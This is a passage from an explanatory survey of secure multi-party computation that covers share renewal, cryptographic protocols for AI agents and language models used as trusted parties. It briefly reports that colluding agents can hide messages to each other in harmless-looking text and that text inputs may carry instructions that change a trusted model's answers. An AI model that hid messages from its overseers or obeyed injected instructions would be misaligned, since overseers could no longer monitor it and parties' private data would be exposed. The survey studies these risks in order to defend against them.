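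The main danger is that a hacker breaks into one server this month and another the next. The servers can guard against this by renewing their shares without changing the key. Suppose the key is 4 and three servers hold the shares 6, 8 and 10 from the line 4 + 2*x*, modulo 11. Together they generate shares of a random line that is 0 at *x* = 0, say 5*x*, and add them to the old ones. The new shares, 0, 7 and 3, lie on the line 4 + 7*x*, so the key is still 4. A hacker who combines the first server's old share, 6, with the second server's new share, 7, gets the wrong key, 5.

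Renewing shares works because the servers delete the old ones. Rival companies might keep theirs in case they later wanted to collude, so the method suits a single owner of all the servers better than a group.

### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents, programs built on language models that act on someone's behalf, now negotiate and exchange data for people who do not trust each other. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that such systems fall outside the threat models of secure computation, especially when the agents talk in ordinary language. Deviations from a cryptographic protocol are clear because it prescribes every message, but a free conversation has no prescribed messages to compare against.

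Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also point out that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, partly because they can hide messages to each other in harmless-looking text, much as players can hide signals in the random-looking numbers of a cryptographic protocol. Cryptographers, by contrast, can use Canetti's composition theorem to combine secure protocols under stated conditions. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want designers of agent systems to draw on both secure computation and the study of incentives.

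One response is to let the adversary choose everything the language model outputs, as Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues do in *AgentCrypt* (2026). The model runs inside a wrapper, an ordinary program that tracks which data the model has seen and encrypts whatever the model sends out. The paper defines security with a simulator, as for other cryptographic protocols, and assumes that the wrapper always works correctly.

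Suppose Alice may see her own salary and Bob's, but not Charlie's. She asks an agent for her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and for Bob's otherwise. She is entitled to see either number, but she can learn from which one she gets whether Charlie earns more than 100,000. The wrapper therefore encrypts the answer so that only someone entitled to see all the data used to produce it can read it, which excludes Alice.

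In tests, the agents chose the right data and the right calculation in over 85% of cases. When they chose wrongly, the answer could be useless, but nobody saw data they weren't entitled to see. Karthikeyan and colleagues deliberately put privacy before correctness. They don't need to know whether an agent would cheat if it stood to gain, but they do need the data's owner to label all private data correctly and whoever runs the wrapper not to tamper with it.

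In *Secure Agents* (2025), by Khambhati, Lee and colleagues, the "agent" is, despite the name, a shared account that several organisations control through secure computation. It orders calculations from cloud services, and none of the organisations sees the details of the orders. The protocol allows for malicious organisations. It only places the orders, and the calculations themselves run at normal speed on the cloud provider's machines, so the organisations presumably have to trust the provider.

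A third approach keeps the agents' preferences secret while they negotiate. In IEICE's *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025), Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi describe agents that must agree on a package of items within a fixed budget. The agents give shares of their utilities to mediators, who repeatedly change one item in the package and usually keep the change if it raises the total utility. Only the final package becomes public. With 17 agents, this took almost three hours on a laptop, compared with about eleven minutes for an older method that reveals every intermediate package.

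The protocol uses three semi-honest mediators, and two of them could recover all the agents' utilities by colluding. The agents also have a reason to lie to the mediators. Suppose the budget covers one of two items. Alice values the first at 6 and the second at 1, while Bob values them at 2 and 9. The totals are 8 and 10, so the mediators choose the second. If Alice claims to value the first at 9, its total rises to 11, the mediators choose it, and she gets a value of 6 instead of 1. Secrecy helps her, because Bob never sees the number she entered. A payment like the tax that Teranishi and colleagues use for averaging could remove the incentive to lie.

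All three systems describe the adversary by what it can do, and none rests its security on what an agent stands to gain.

### A model as the trusted party

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the trusted party that secure multi-party computation protocols imitate. In its Trusted Capable Model Environment, the parties send their private data to a machine learning model that runs in isolation and returns the answer. For the millionaires' problem, the two would agree on a model and a prompt for checking whether A is bigger than B. They would also agree that both inputs must be whole numbers of limited size and that the model may output only "first" or "second".

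The model must be good enough at the task and must not retain what it has seen. The parties must also be able to check that the agreed model, prompt and rules are in use. The main attraction is that it can handle questions nobody can write as a circuit. For example, research groups could find out whether they are working on the same problem without describing their projects to each other.

A real trusted party makes the proof, the simulator and the threshold unnecessary. Participants only have to send their inputs, so they have no shares to compare in private and no tedious checks to skip. This removes many of the temptations that cryptographers otherwise have to design around.

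A prompt in ordinary language replaces the exact functionality, so the correct answer may be unclear. Shumailov and colleagues call the resulting guarantees heuristic, which makes them weaker than a proof. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model far weaker than current ones, to check whether colourings of small networks were valid. It was right only 35% of the time and recognised 14% of the valid colourings. It did better at writing a program to do the checking, which suggests that exact tasks are better left to ordinary code.

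Under the standard definition, corrupted parties can refuse to take part, lie about their inputs, or take the result and stop early. A trusted model that sends all the answers at once removes only the last of these freedoms, and whoever runs the machine could still switch it off or hold an answer back. A research group could still lie, for example, by entering projects it is not working on to find out what its rivals are doing. A model without memory would have no record that the same group had already tried ten other projects, so something outside the model would have to count the attempts.

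Text inputs give participants a freedom they do not have in the ideal world, because a text might contain instructions that change how the model answers everyone. Limits on inputs and outputs reduce this risk. Checking exactly which model is running generally requires its parameters to be public, which lets an attacker practise on a private copy.

Duddu and He (2026) present what they call the first implementation of such a system in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They run a language model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that other software cannot read and that can sign a statement of which program it is running. In one example, Bob asks whether the symptoms in Alice's medical document fit a particular heart condition. They train the model to resist requests for sensitive details, and a second program rewrites answers that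 would reveal those details.

The parties may be malicious and ask questions designed to extract secrets, but Duddu and He define confidentiality as keeping sensitive inputs out of the answers, which is narrower than the standard definition. The answers to a long series of yes-or-no questions could reveal most of the document to Bob, even if no single answer repeats it. Bob in effect chooses the functionality himself, so which questions he is allowed to ask matters as much as how safely the machine answers them.

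Bogetoft and colleagues had already considered secure hardware for the sugar beet auction. They objected that somebody has to install, update and administer a box that sees all the data, as with any other computer. With signed statements about the running program, the parties no longer have to trust the machine's owner, but they still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and He also leave out attacks that infer secrets from things like timing or power use. Reading the farmers' bids required two organisations with different interests, whereas a single manufacturer with a secret way into its chips could read everything.
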